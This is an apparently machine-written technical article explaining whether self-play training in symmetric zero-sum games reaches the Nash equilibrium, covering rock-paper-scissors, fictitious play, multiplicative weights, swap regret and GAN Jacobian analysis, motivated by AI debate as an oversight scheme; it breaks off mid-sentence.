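# Training one network against itself in a symmetric zero-sum game: does it reach the Nash equilibrium?

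## One network on both sides of a zero-sum game

Self-play trains a neural network on a game by having it play against a copy of itself. After each batch of games, an optimizer changes the network's parameters to make winning moves more likely, and the copy receives the new parameters before they play again. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program learned this way in the 1990s, as did later programs for chess and Go, and developers now train language models by the same method. Most of these games are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average, but self-play may never find an equilibrium even when one exists.

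Whether training reaches the equilibrium matters to AI safety researchers because of debate, a proposed oversight scheme in which AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge decides who wins, so one debater's win is the other's loss. Debate is meant to produce good behaviour at the equilibrium of this game, so the case for it applies to a trained system only if training ends at or near that equilibrium.

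### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand and shows most of the difficulties. The table gives the payoff to the player who picks the row against an opponent who picks the column.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Such a table is called a payoff matrix, written here as A. A player who always makes the same choice is easy to beat, so players randomize. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action. For example, x = (½, ¼, ¼) means playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. When one player plays x and the other plays y, the first player's average payoff is f(x,y) = xᵀAy, the sum of the table's entries, each weighted by how often it comes up.

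The game is also symmetric. Swapping the players only flips the sign of the payoff, so f(x,y) = −f(y,x), and the payoff matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning every entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, extended the definition from tables to neural networks, where x and y are the weights of two networks and f(x,y) can be the probability that x beats y, minus one half. A network that wins 60% of its games against another has a payoff of 0.1, and its opponent has −0.1.

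John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every zero-sum matrix game has a value, the average payoff that the first player can guarantee and that the second player can keep the first from exceeding. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) notes that the value of a symmetric game is 0. Setting y = x in the symmetry condition gives f(x,x) = −f(x,x), so f(x,x) = 0, and anyone who plays against an exact copy breaks even on average. If the value were positive, the first player would have a strategy with a positive average payoff against every opponent, but the second player could adopt the same strategy and hold that payoff to zero. The same argument with the players exchanged rules out a negative value.

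A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a symmetric zero-sum game, both players can use the same equilibrium strategy x*, which satisfies f(x,x*) ≤ 0 for every x. In rock-paper-scissors, x* is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and every action earns zero on average against it.

The minimax theorem applies to mixtures of strategies, so there may be no single setting of a network's weights that is unbeatable. For example, if one network always plays rock, another paper and a third scissors, each loses to one of the others, and the best strategy is to pick among the three at random with equal probability. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore define equilibria as mixtures of networks that beat or tie every other mixture. A network that outputs probabilities over moves, as most game-playing policies do, can do some of this mixing internally.

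Exploitability measures a strategy's distance from equilibrium by payoff. It is the average amount that an opponent who knows the strategy and plays the best response wins against it. Against x = (½, ¼, ¼), rock earns 0, scissors earns −¼, and paper earns ½ − ¼ = ¼, so the exploitability of x is ¼. "Always rock" has exploitability 1, the worst possible, and the equilibrium has exploitability 0.

### The self-play loop

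Balduzzi and colleagues describe self-play as a loop with one step, which searches for new weights that do better against a frozen copy of the current network. The loop then repeats with the new network. The search can use gradients, reinforcement learning or evolution.

In *GameSmith* (2026), a language model plays synthesized games against a copy of itself. For each optimizer step, the model plays several sampled games, repeating each one with fresh random seeds. Each decision's score is the final result minus the result expected from that seat and minus a term for how good the position already was. The optimizer makes decisions with positive scores more likely. Neither subtracted term depends on the chosen move, so subtracting them doesn't change the direction of the average update.

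One set of weights can play both sides because the network receives the game from the point of view of the player it is controlling. *Competitive Policy Optimization* (2020) swaps the order of the inputs so that each player's own state comes first. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) shows by induction that in a symmetric game, two separate players stay identical at every step if they start from the same strategy and apply the same deterministic rule at the same time. Sharing weights makes no difference in this idealized case. In practice, it keeps the two players identical, whereas separate networks would drift apart because each would learn from its own random sample of games.

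The favourable case for self-play is a game in which each network has a rating r and the payoff is the difference in ratings, f(x,y) = r(x) − r(y). A network that beats its predecessor then has a higher rating, so it also beats all earlier predecessors. Balduzzi and colleagues call such games transitive and point out that self-play implicitly relies on something like this property. Rock-paper-scissors is at the opposite extreme. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, so a player that starts with rock and switches each round to the move that beats its last one is back at rock after three rounds.

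### Why the opponent's copy must stay fixed

Without the frozen copy, the training objective would be f(θ,θ), the payoff of the network θ against itself. This payoff is zero for every θ, so its gradient is also zero, and gradient ascent would leave the network unchanged.

Let ∇₁f be the gradient with respect to the first player's parameters and ∇₂f the gradient with respect to the second's. A small change in θ alters both copies of the network, so the total gradient is ∇₁f(θ,θ) + ∇₂f(θ,θ). Differentiating the symmetry condition gives ∇₂f(θ,θ) = −∇₁f(θ,θ). The total gradient is therefore zero, because the change affects both copies' play equally.

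*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) proves the same fact for games that unfold over many moves. The paper uses the total gradient in symmetric games that are not zero-sum, such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Following it there amounts to training both players on the sum of their rewards, which encourages cooperation. In a zero-sum game that sum is always zero, so the total gradient is zero too.

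Training therefore has to hold the opponent's copy fixed and differentiate only through the first argument. The result is the self-play gradient:

v(θ) = ∇₁f(θ,θ)

In code, the difference can be a single sign. Suppose the network plays both seats of a game, and R is the first seat's result. For each seat, the usual policy-gradient method computes the direction in parameter space that would make that seat's moves more likely, g₁ for the first seat and g₂ for the second. Crediting each seat with its own result gives the update R·g₁ − R·g₂, which on average equals twice v(θ). Crediting both seats with the first seat's result gives R·g₁ + R·g₂, which on average equals zero. Any finite batch still produces nonzero updates in the second version, so the weights keep moving, but at random. A related mistake removes even this noise. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic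 Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that the updates of one group-normalized training method cancel exactly when it scores the same output in both roles.

For a matrix game in which the parameters are the probabilities themselves, the self-play gradient is v(x) = Ax, the vector of each action's expected payoff against the current strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the gradient at x = (½, ¼, ¼) is (0, ¼, −¼), so a gradient step makes paper more likely and scissors less likely. This improves the payoff against the current opponent, but the opponent's strategy changes in the same way.

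The network's average result against itself is zero however well it plays, so it gives no information about training progress. Because v(θ) is not the derivative of f(θ,θ), there is also no rising training curve of the usual kind. Whether the updates settle down depends on the Jacobian of v, the matrix of derivatives that describes how v changes from point to point.

### Games with two different roles

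Many games give the players different roles. In chess, White moves first, and in a debate, one side may argue for a claim and the other against it. Let V(x,y) be the payoff to the first role when network x plays it and network y plays the second. In general, V(x,y) is not equal to −V(y,x), and V(θ,θ) need not be zero, because one role may have an advantage.

A coin toss repairs this. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* describes the classical device, role-based symmetrization (2017): chance assigns the roles with probability ½ each before play begins, and a strategy now has to cover both roles. When x meets y, it plays the first role half the time and earns V(x,y), and the second role half the time and earns −V(y,x). Its average payoff is

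f(x,y) = ½[V(x,y) − V(y,x)]

Exchanging x and y flips the sign of the payoff, so the new game is symmetric and its value is zero. If perfect play gives the first role an advantage of 0.2, each player has that advantage in half the games and faces it in the other half, so the average payoff is zero.

The new game also keeps the old equilibria. Write a strategy as a pair, x₁ for the first role and x₂ for the second, and let u be the first role's payoff in the original game. A best-responding opponent picks its play in each role to do as well as possible, and wins on average

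½[max u(y₁,x₂) − min u(x₁,y₂)]

where the maximum runs over all y₁ and the minimum over all y₂. This is the same formula that Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives for exploitability in two-player zero-sum games generally. It equals zero exactly when x₁ and x₂ are best responses to each other, that is, when they form an equilibrium of the original game. The derivation takes for granted that a player can change its play in one role without touching the other. Two separate policies allow that. In a single network the same weights produce both, and the freedom is only approximate.

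For the symmetrized game, the self-play gradient is v(θ) = ½[∇₁V(θ,θ) − ∇₂V(θ,θ)]. Gradient ascent on V(θ,θ) itself would add the two terms instead of subtracting the second, and so would train the network to make the first role win, even by playing the second role badly.

The construction requires a network that can play either role. Balduzzi and colleagues exclude generative adversarial networks, in which a generator makes fake images and a discriminator tries to spot them, because putting the discriminator's weights into the generator would be meaningless. A language model can play either role because a prompt can specify which side it is on.

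### Four meanings of "converges"

Papers on self-play often report that a method converges, and the word covers at least four different results.

The oldest kind of theorem is about the average iterate, the mean of all the strategies played during training. If a player cycles through rock, paper and scissors forever, the average of its play tends to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the exact equilibrium, even though the strategy in use at any moment has exploitability 1. Proofs of this kind usually bound regret, which is how much more the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned than the learner did. A self-play learner's expected payoff against itself is zero, so its regret after T rounds is the most that any one strategy could have won against the whole sequence of past opponents. In a matrix game, that regret divided by T equals the exploitability of the average strategy, so the average approaches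 equilibrium if regret grows more slowly than T. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves such bounds for generalized versions of rock-paper-scissors. Averaging is awkward for neural networks, however, because averaging the weights does not average the behaviour. A developer would have to store many old networks and draw one at random for each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture.

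Developers normally deploy the network that exists when training stops, so the useful result for them is convergence of the last iterate, which is considerably harder to get. At x = (½, ¼, ¼) the self-play gradient was (0, ¼, −¼), while the direction to the equilibrium is (−⅙, 1/12, 1/12). The dot product of these two vectors is zero, so the gradient is perpendicular to the line from x to the equilibrium. A plain gradient step from x, however small, therefore ends slightly farther from the equilibrium.

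Training may also stop at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. At a first-order equilibrium, no small change to a player's own parameters improves its payoff to first order. Away from any boundary on the parameters, this means v(θ) = 0. Anagnostides and colleagues note that a symmetric game with a smooth payoff always has a symmetric first-order equilibrium if the set of allowed parameters is convex (without dents) and compact (bounded and including its edge). When the parameters are the probabilities of a matrix game, a first-order equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, because the payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) proves the corresponding equivalence for matrix games with an added regularizing term.

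That guarantee does not hold for networks. In a transitive game whose rating r has two peaks of different heights, training can stop on the lower peak, where no small change helps, even though a player on the higher peak would win. A similar problem arises even in rock-paper-scissors when the parameters are scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities, as in most neural policies. Against a policy that plays rock 99.8% of the time and paper and scissors 0.1% each, a player who always chose paper would win 0.997 per game on average. Yet the gradient on the policy's score for paper is only about 0.001, because the softmax multiplies each action's advantage by its current probability. A developer who saw such small updates could easily conclude that training had finished.

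The weakest claim, and the usual one in experiments with large networks, is that exploitability falls. A drop from 0.5 to 0.1 is progress, but some opponent can still win on average, and the drop by itself does not imply that the strategy is converging. Exploitability is also hard to measure, because it requires finding the best response to a large network. Murphy notes that researchers can use deep reinforcement learning to look for one. If the opponent they find falls short of the best, its winnings understate the true exploitability, so a low figure can result from a poor search as well as from a strong policy.

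## 1951 to 2018: average play converges while current play cycles

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 as a way to compute equilibria. In each round, every player counts how often the opponent has used each action and plays the best response to those frequencies. Julia Robinson published the first convergence proof for this kind of learning the same year, showing that the frequencies converge to equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game.

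In a symmetric game, two players who start with the same action and break ties the same way always choose the same action, so one set of scores describes them both. An action's score is the total payoff it would have earned against all past play, and each player picks the action with the highest score. In rock-paper-scissors, each round of rock adds 1 to paper's score, subtracts 1 from scissors' score, and leaves rock's score unchanged because rock ties with itself.

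Suppose the players open with rock and keep their current action when scores are tied. After one round the scores for rock, paper and scissors are (0, 1, −1), so they switch to paper. After three rounds of paper the scores are (−3, 1, 2), so they switch to scissors. From then on, each run is three rounds longer than the one before (six of scissors, nine of rock, twelve of paper), while the leading score rises by only 1 per run.

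The exploitability of the average strategy is the leading score divided by the number of rounds. It falls from 0.08 after 100 rounds, when the leading score is 8, to 0.0082 after 10,000 rounds, when the leading score is 82. But the strategy played in each round is a single action, which has exploitability 1, and by round 10,000 the players repeat the same action for 246 rounds in a row.

Because run lengths grow steadily, K runs take a number of rounds proportional to K², and the exploitability of average play falls as 1/√t after t rounds. If the tie-breaking rule instead makes players switch whenever another action ties their current one, the runs settle at three rounds each, the leading score never exceeds 1, and the exploitability falls as 1/t. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that the 1/√t rate holds under any tie-breaking rule on their generalized rock-paper-scissors games.

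Convergence can be much slower in other games. Robinson's argument guarantees only a rate of t^(−1/(2n−2)) when each player has n actions. With ten actions, the error bound halves only after the number of rounds grows about 262,000-fold. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is 1/√t in every zero-sum game. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found a counterexample in 2014, but it relied on an adversary to break ties. Wang's *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) gives a ten-action game where the rate is t^(−1/3) however ties are broken.

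Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that no single power of t holds as a convergence rate for all games. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they built a symmetric game with (k+1)² − 5 actions where the rate is t^(−1/k), and they checked the proof by computer. They start from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly add actions. These let play run through a long stretch of the smaller game's cycle, then restore the relative scores so that another stretch can begin from a higher leading score. After q phases, the leading score is proportional to q^(k−1) and the elapsed time to q^k, so their ratio shrinks as 1/q, or t^(−1/k). In the 20-action game, where k is 4, halving the exploitability takes 16 times as many rounds. Both players in these games choose the same action in every round, so the slow cases include self-play.

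### Low regret makes the average an equilibrium

Robinson's proof covers one algorithm. A shorter argument covers every algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Let identical players use the strategies x₁, x₂, …, x_T in a symmetric matrix game. Their regret is

R_T = max over x of Σ f(x,x_t) − Σ f(x_t,x_t)

The second sum is zero, as always in symmetric self-play. The payoff f(x,x_t) = xᵀAx_t is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the total payoff against the sequence is T times the payoff against its average x̄:

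R_T = max over x of Σ xᵀAx_t = T · max over x of xᵀAx̄

The last maximum is the exploitability of x̄, so that exploitability equals R_T/T. If regret grows no faster than √T, the exploitability of the average strategy falls at least as fast as 1/√T. When the two players differ, the same steps show that the sum of their regrets, divided by T, equals the total that best responses could win against the two average strategies.

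The standard algorithm with such a guarantee is multiplicative weights. It multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of the step size η times that action's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Cheung's *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* gives the usual bound on its regret per round after T rounds as 2η + C/(ηT), where C depends on the starting point. With a fixed step size, the bound never drops below 2η. A step size proportional to 1/√T makes both terms shrink as 1/√T.

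Fictitious play has no such guarantee against arbitrary opponents. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. An opponent who knew that a player was using fictitious play could predict each choice and win every round. The regret of fictitious play stays low only because the other player follows the same rule.

The regret argument puts no limit on the individual strategies, which can go on cycling while their average converges.

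### In continuous time, play orbits the equilibrium

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, asked whether the strategies themselves ever settle down. They studied learning in continuous time, the limit of ever smaller steps. In that limit multiplicative weights becomes the replicator dynamics, which biologists use as a model of natural selection:

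dx_i/dt = x_i[(Ax)_i − xᵀAx]

An action gains probability when it earns more than the average. In symmetric self-play the average xᵀAx is zero, so the equation reduces to dx_i/dt = x_i(Ax)_i.

Suppose the game has an interior equilibrium x*, meaning one that gives every action a positive probability. No action earns more than zero against x*. The average of these payoffs, weighted by x*, is x*ᵀAx* = 0. Since every weight is positive, every action must earn exactly zero, so Ax* = 0.

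The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current strategy x is from x*:

KL(x*‖x) = Σ x*_i ln(x*_i/x_i)

It is zero when x equals x* and grows without limit as any action that x* uses loses its probability. Its rate of change under the replicator dynamics is

d/dt KL(x*‖x) = −Σ x*_i(Ax)_i = −x*ᵀAx = xᵀAx* = 0

The third equality holds because A is skew-symmetric, and the last because Ax* = 0. The divergence therefore never changes, so a player who starts away from equilibrium never gets closer. In rock-paper-scissors, this means the product of the three probabilities stays constant, which confines play to a closed loop around (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Play that starts at (½, ¼, ¼) returns there on every lap.

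With more actions, the path may not form a closed loop, but almost every path still returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. Mertikopoulos and colleagues derived it from two facts. First, a conserved quantity like the one above keeps play away from the boundary. Second, the dynamics preserve volume when we plot play by each action's cumulative payoff relative to the others. A set of starting points changes shape over time but keeps its volume, so it cannot contract to an equilibrium.

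Their theorem holds for almost all pairs of starting strategies, so it may not cover pairs of identical strategies, which are a negligible fraction of the total. The argument still works for identical players because the rate at which volume changes is then the trace of the product of the skew-symmetric matrix A and a symmetric matrix, and this trace is always zero.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues also proved recurrence for the whole follow-the-regularized-leader family, in which a player maximizes its cumulative payoff minus a penalty for extreme strategies. Different penalties give different methods, including multiplicative weights and a form of gradient ascent. In continuous time, the average regret of all these methods falls as 1/t, faster than the discrete-time guarantee, yet play keeps cycling. Low regret is therefore not evidence that the current strategy is converging.

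Self-play makes some lasting progress when no equilibrium uses every action. Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that the probability of playing an action that no equilibrium uses falls to zero, and that play then cycles among the remaining actions. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth action that lost to the other three, the network would learn to avoid it and then cycle among rock, paper and scissors. Play converges only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium always uses the same action.

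### With finite steps, play spirals outward

A computer takes steps of finite size. One step of multiplicative weights against an identical copy is

x_i′ = x_i exp(η(Ax)_i)/Z, where Z = Σ x_j exp(η(Ax)_j)

Substituting this into the KL divergence gives a change of ln Z − η·x*ᵀAx, and the second term is zero as before. Z is the average of exp(η(Ax)_j) under the current strategy x. The exponential function curves upwards, so this average is at least the exponential of η times the average payoff, which is exp(0) = 1, and ln Z is never negative. It is zero only if every action earns the same against x, and if x uses every action, this makes it an equilibrium. From any other strategy that uses every action, each step increases the divergence.

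The table shows this process in rock-paper-scissors from (½, ¼, ¼) with η = 1, a large step size that makes the drift easy to see. At the start, rock earns 0, paper ¼ and scissors −¼. Multiplying the probabilities by 1, e^0.25 = 1.284 and e^−0.25 = 0.779 gives 0.500, 0.321 and 0.195. These sum to Z = 1.016, and dividing by Z gives the second row.

| Step | Rock | Paper | Scissors | KL divergence | Exploitability |
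|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.492 | 0.316 | 0.192 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.418 | 0.157 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.318 | 0.530 | 0.152 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.607 | 0.182 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.142 | 0.103 | 0.755 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.869 | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

By step 14, paper and scissors are equally likely again, so play has completed a cycle. In continuous time it would have returned to (½, ¼, ¼), but here rock has risen to 87%. The average of the 14 strategies before that point is (0.333, 0.289, 0.378), which has an exploitability of 0.09, compared with 0.80 for the current strategy. The current strategy's exploitability falls temporarily, from 0.30 at step 1 to 0.21 at step 3, though the divergence grows throughout. A developer who measured exploitability only over those three steps would wrongly conclude that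 training was approaching equilibrium.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. With step size η, each step adds divergence roughly proportional to η², and the number of steps per lap is roughly proportional to 1/η. A step size ten times smaller therefore adds about a tenth as much divergence per lap.

In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved that this drift takes play to the boundary, where some action's probability approaches zero. They extended the result to players with different step sizes, to some decreasing step sizes and to other follow-the-regularized-leader methods. Cheung independently proved the result for multiplicative weights with constant steps, and showed that play does not settle on the boundary. If the game's only equilibrium uses every action, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the steps are small enough, at least two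 of the probabilities repeatedly fall below any positive threshold and recover above a fixed level.

Cheung and Piliouras (2020) note in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* that an action whose probability has fallen to δ needs at least on the order of (1/η)·ln(1/δ) steps to return to a normal level, so the player may stay near a single action for a long time. They also describe the dynamics as chaotic because the volume of a set of starting points, measured in the space of cumulative payoffs, grows exponentially. Two runs that differ only in how the computer rounds numbers can therefore end far apart.

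The order of updates also matters. Kim and Bailey's *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) analyses gradient steps by players who take turns, with the second responding to the first's new strategy. For strategies without boundaries, this procedure exactly conserves the sum of the squared distances to equilibrium and a small correction. With small enough steps, play then circles the equilibrium, whereas simultaneous gradient steps diverge. A shared network cannot take turns because every update changes both players at once, so a developer would have to keep two sets of weights to imitate this procedure.

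### Identical players with identical starts

Although both players move at once in self-play, their symmetry makes some stronger results possible. Lazarsfeld and colleagues studied gradient descent with a constant step size on games whose actions form a ring, where each action beats one neighbour, loses to the other and ties with the rest. The size of the wins can vary around the ring. They proved that, for nearly every starting strategy shared by both players, regret grows no faster than √T if the step size is large enough for that strategy.

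This is surprising because the usual theory requires steps that shrink as 1/√T. In the version studied, the player adds up all past payoffs, multiplies the totals by the step size and moves to the nearest valid list of probabilities. With a large step, the first update puts all the probability on one action. Play eventually goes round the ring in the same order as fictitious play, with at most a few rounds of mixing between neighbouring actions at each switch. As in the fictitious-play example, the leading score rises by a bounded amount per switch and each run's length is proportional to that score, which gives the √T bound.

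In the paper's simulations, large constant steps had lower regret than steps proportional to 1/√T. Whether the √T bound holds for small constant steps is still an open question. The result is favorable only for average play, because the method achieves low regret by playing a single, fully exploitable action in most rounds.

Paes Leme, Piliouras and Schneider, in *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play*, obtained a result about the strategies themselves by asking for more than low regret. Ordinary regret compares a player's earnings with those of one fixed action. Swap regret compares them with the earnings from the best rule for replacing actions, such as "whenever you played rock, play paper instead". Let π be a rule that assigns a replacement to each action, and let π(x) be the strategy x after those replacements. Then

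SwapRegret_T = max over π of Σ f(π(x_t),x_t) − Σ f(x_t,x_t)

Suppose two identical players both cycle through rock, paper and scissors in step, so every round is a tie. Over each full cycle, any fixed action would have won, lost and tied once, so ordinary regret is zero. But replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock would have won every round, so swap regret after T rounds is T, the largest possible for players who always tie. The players' choices are perfectly correlated, which shows up in swap regret but not in ordinary regret.

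Paes Leme and colleagues proved that in almost every symmetric zero-sum game, identical players with the same start and vanishing swap regret per round are close to the Nash equilibrium in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. Low swap regret brings the long-run frequencies of action pairs to a correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution where no replacement rule helps either player. In almost every symmetric zero-sum game, the only correlated equilibrium is the one where both players independently use the same Nash strategy y. So the average of the products x_t x_tᵀ tends to yyᵀ, and the average of x_t tends to y. The mean squared distance between x_t and y then tends to

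‖y‖² − 2‖y‖² + ‖y‖² = 0

and the strategies can be far from y only rarely. If the players had different strategies, the average would contain products of one player's strategy with the other's, and this calculation would not work.

In one experiment, two identical players learned rock-paper-scissors for 10,000 steps. With multiplicative weights, each matching pair of actions had an average probability of 0.120, and each mismatched pair had 0.105. With an algorithm by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour that keeps swap regret low, the strategies approached equilibrium. All nine pairs then had an average probability of 0.111, as independent play at equilibrium requires. The same algorithm failed to converge when the players started from different strategies.

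Symmetric self-play therefore has an advantage here over two separately trained players. But the theorem allows occasional departures from equilibrium forever, so it does not guarantee that the final strategy is good. It also does not cover the simplest algorithms, such as multiplicative weights and fictitious play. Both ignore the order in which past play occurred, and Paes Leme and colleagues proved that no method that ignores this order can guarantee low swap regret.

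The theorem also doesn't automatically cover a game made symmetric by assigning roles at random. In matching pennies with random roles, a player can choose heads or tails at random separately for each role, or choose once at random and use that choice for both. Only one role comes up per game, so both strategies are equilibria, and the proof requires a unique equilibrium.

### Averaging the strategies of neural networks

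Most of these guarantees are about average play, which is easy to compute when a strategy is a short list of probabilities. Averaging a neural network's weights, however, does not average its play. Suppose a network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, chooses between rock and paper and plays paper with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w₁w₂)). It plays paper 98% of the time with weights (2, 2) and also with weights (−2, −2), because the product is 4 in both cases. The average of the two strategies therefore also plays paper 98% of the time, but the average of the weights is (0, 0), which plays paper only half the time.

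The regret argument fails at the same point, because it requires the payoff against the average opponent to equal the average of the payoffs against each opponent. This holds when the average opponent is a network picked at random from those opponents, but generally not when it is a single network with their averaged weights.

The direct solution is to store checkpoints, which are copies of the network from different points in training, and draw one at random for each game. The player must use that checkpoint for the whole game, because averaging the checkpoints' probabilities move by move would give too much weight to networks that rarely reach the position. Storing every checkpoint soon takes a lot of space, so a developer would keep a sample, which only approximates the full average.

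Checkpoints can also serve as training opponents. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, compared several ways to choose the opponent. Training against the latest network produced orbits in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. Drawing a past network at random loosely resembles fictitious play. The learner faces the historical average, but a gradient step only moves towards a best response, while fictitious play finds a full one in every round. Zhong and colleagues point out that even fictitious play guarantees convergence only for the average, so a developer who trains against old checkpoints and deploys only the newest network does not get that guarantee. In their experiments, random past opponents led to slower learning than their own method, which trains several agents at once and matches each with its hardest opponent in the group.

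Another substitute is to train a second network to imitate the average. Johannes Heinrich and colleagues had adapted fictitious play to games with many moves. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists this extension among the method's applications. In 2016 Heinrich and David Silver combined it with deep learning as neural fictitious self-play. Each agent has two networks. One uses reinforcement learning to find a best response to the opponents' behaviour. The other learns to predict the first network's moves from a random sample kept over the whole of training. Because the sample covers early and late training evenly, the second network's predictions approximate average play. During training the agents mostly play from this second network, so each agent learns a best response to something close to its opponents' average play.

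The imitating network is the one to deploy, and it replaces the whole store of checkpoints. How well it plays depends on how accurately it imitates and how close the other network comes to a true best response, and the matrix-game proofs don't guarantee either. Avoiding the average requires a different update, such as an optimistic or extragradient step, or one that regularizes towards a reference policy.

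## 2017 to 2018: why the self-play gradient rotates

Researchers saw the same cycling in neural networks when they trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pit a generator of fake images against a discriminator. In *The Numerics of GANs*, Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017) trained a small GAN on data that formed eight tight clusters around a circle. Each network followed its own gradient, and both updated at the same time. Over 20,000 steps, the generator's output jumped from cluster to cluster and never settled.

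To find the cause, they joined the two gradients into one vector field and studied its Jacobian J. At a rest point the field is zero, and a small displacement u from that point changes at the rate Ju, so the eigenvalues of J determine what happens nearby. An eigenvalue −a + ib means that a displacement shrinks at rate a while turning at speed b. One training step of size η multiplies the displacement's squared length by

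(1 − ηa)² + η²b²

Training approaches the rest point only if this factor is below 1, which requires a > 0 and

η < 2a/(a² + b²)

Suppose b = 1. If a = 0.1, the best step size is about 0.1, and the distance to the rest point halves every 139 steps. If a = 0.01, the best step size is about 0.01, and halving takes about 13,900 steps. If a = 0, no step size reduces the distance. Without rotation, a small value of a would do little harm, because a developer could take larger steps. Mescheder and colleagues found that a was very close to zero for most eigenvalues near the equilibrium of their GAN.

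A year later, the same group's *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduced the problem to a GAN with two parameters. The generator always outputs the number θ, the real data are always 0, and the discriminator scores an input x as ψx. While θ is positive, ψ rises and pushes θ down. But ψ is largest when θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots, and the same thing happens on the other side. In continuous time θ² + ψ² never changes, but with simultaneous finite steps it grows at every learning rate. Larger GANs can have some damping. Nagarajan and Kolter had proved that, under some further conditions, every eigenvalue has a > 0 if the data spread smoothly over the whole input space. Images probably occupy only a thin slice of that space, which leaves some directions with little or no damping. GAN researchers still use the eigenvalue test, for example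 in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025).

### Splitting the Jacobian

Gradient ascent on a single function cannot cycle. Its Jacobian is a table of second derivatives, which is symmetric, and symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues. Balduzzi, Racaniere and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, used this fact to separate the two effects. Every square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric matrix:

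J = ½(J + Jᵀ) + ½(J − Jᵀ)

If the Jacobian J is symmetric everywhere, the game is a potential game. The players' gradients are then parts of the gradient of one function, and training climbs that function. If J is antisymmetric everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations for mechanical systems that conserve energy. In a Hamiltonian game, continuous-time training conserves the length of the joint gradient v, so the gradient never shrinks. Half the squared length of v changes at the rate vᵀJv, which is zero because vᵀJv equals its own negative when J is antisymmetric.

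A zero-sum game can be a Hamiltonian game or a potential game. The game xᵀAy is Hamiltonian when the parameters are unconstrained. If instead one player chooses x to minimize x² + y² and the other chooses y to maximize it, neither player's gradient depends on the other's choice, so there is no rotation and the game is a potential game. Most games have both a Hamiltonian and a potential component, and several corrected training algorithms were based on separating the two.

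The split applies to the Jacobian at one point at a time. It does not divide the game itself into a potential game and a Hamiltonian one, because the symmetric parts at different points need not be the second derivatives of any single function. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) does divide the game itself when there are finitely many actions, and *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways to do so for games with continuous parameters. Stability near a rest point depends only on the Jacobian there, so the simpler split is enough to analyze it.

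### The Jacobian of a network that plays itself

With shared weights there is only one parameter vector, and the field is the self-play gradient v(θ) = ∇₁f(θ,θ). A change in θ affects v twice, once through the player's own parameters and once through the opponent's copy. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of v is

∇₁₁f(θ,θ) + ∇₁₂f(θ,θ) = S + A

S is the curvature of a player's payoff in its own parameters, with the opponent held fixed. It is a matrix of ordinary second derivatives, so it is symmetric. A describes the interaction: its entry A_ij is the rate at which the gradient on the player's parameter i changes as the opponent's parameter j changes. Differentiating f(x,y) = −f(y,x) once by x_i and once by y_j gives

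(∇₁₂f)_ij at (x,y) = −(∇₁₂f)_ji at (y,x)

Setting x = y = θ turns this into A_ij = −A_ji, so A is antisymmetric. In symmetric self-play, the symmetric part of the Jacobian is therefore the player's own curvature, and the antisymmetric part is the interaction.

Near a rest point, half the squared length of a displacement u changes at the rate

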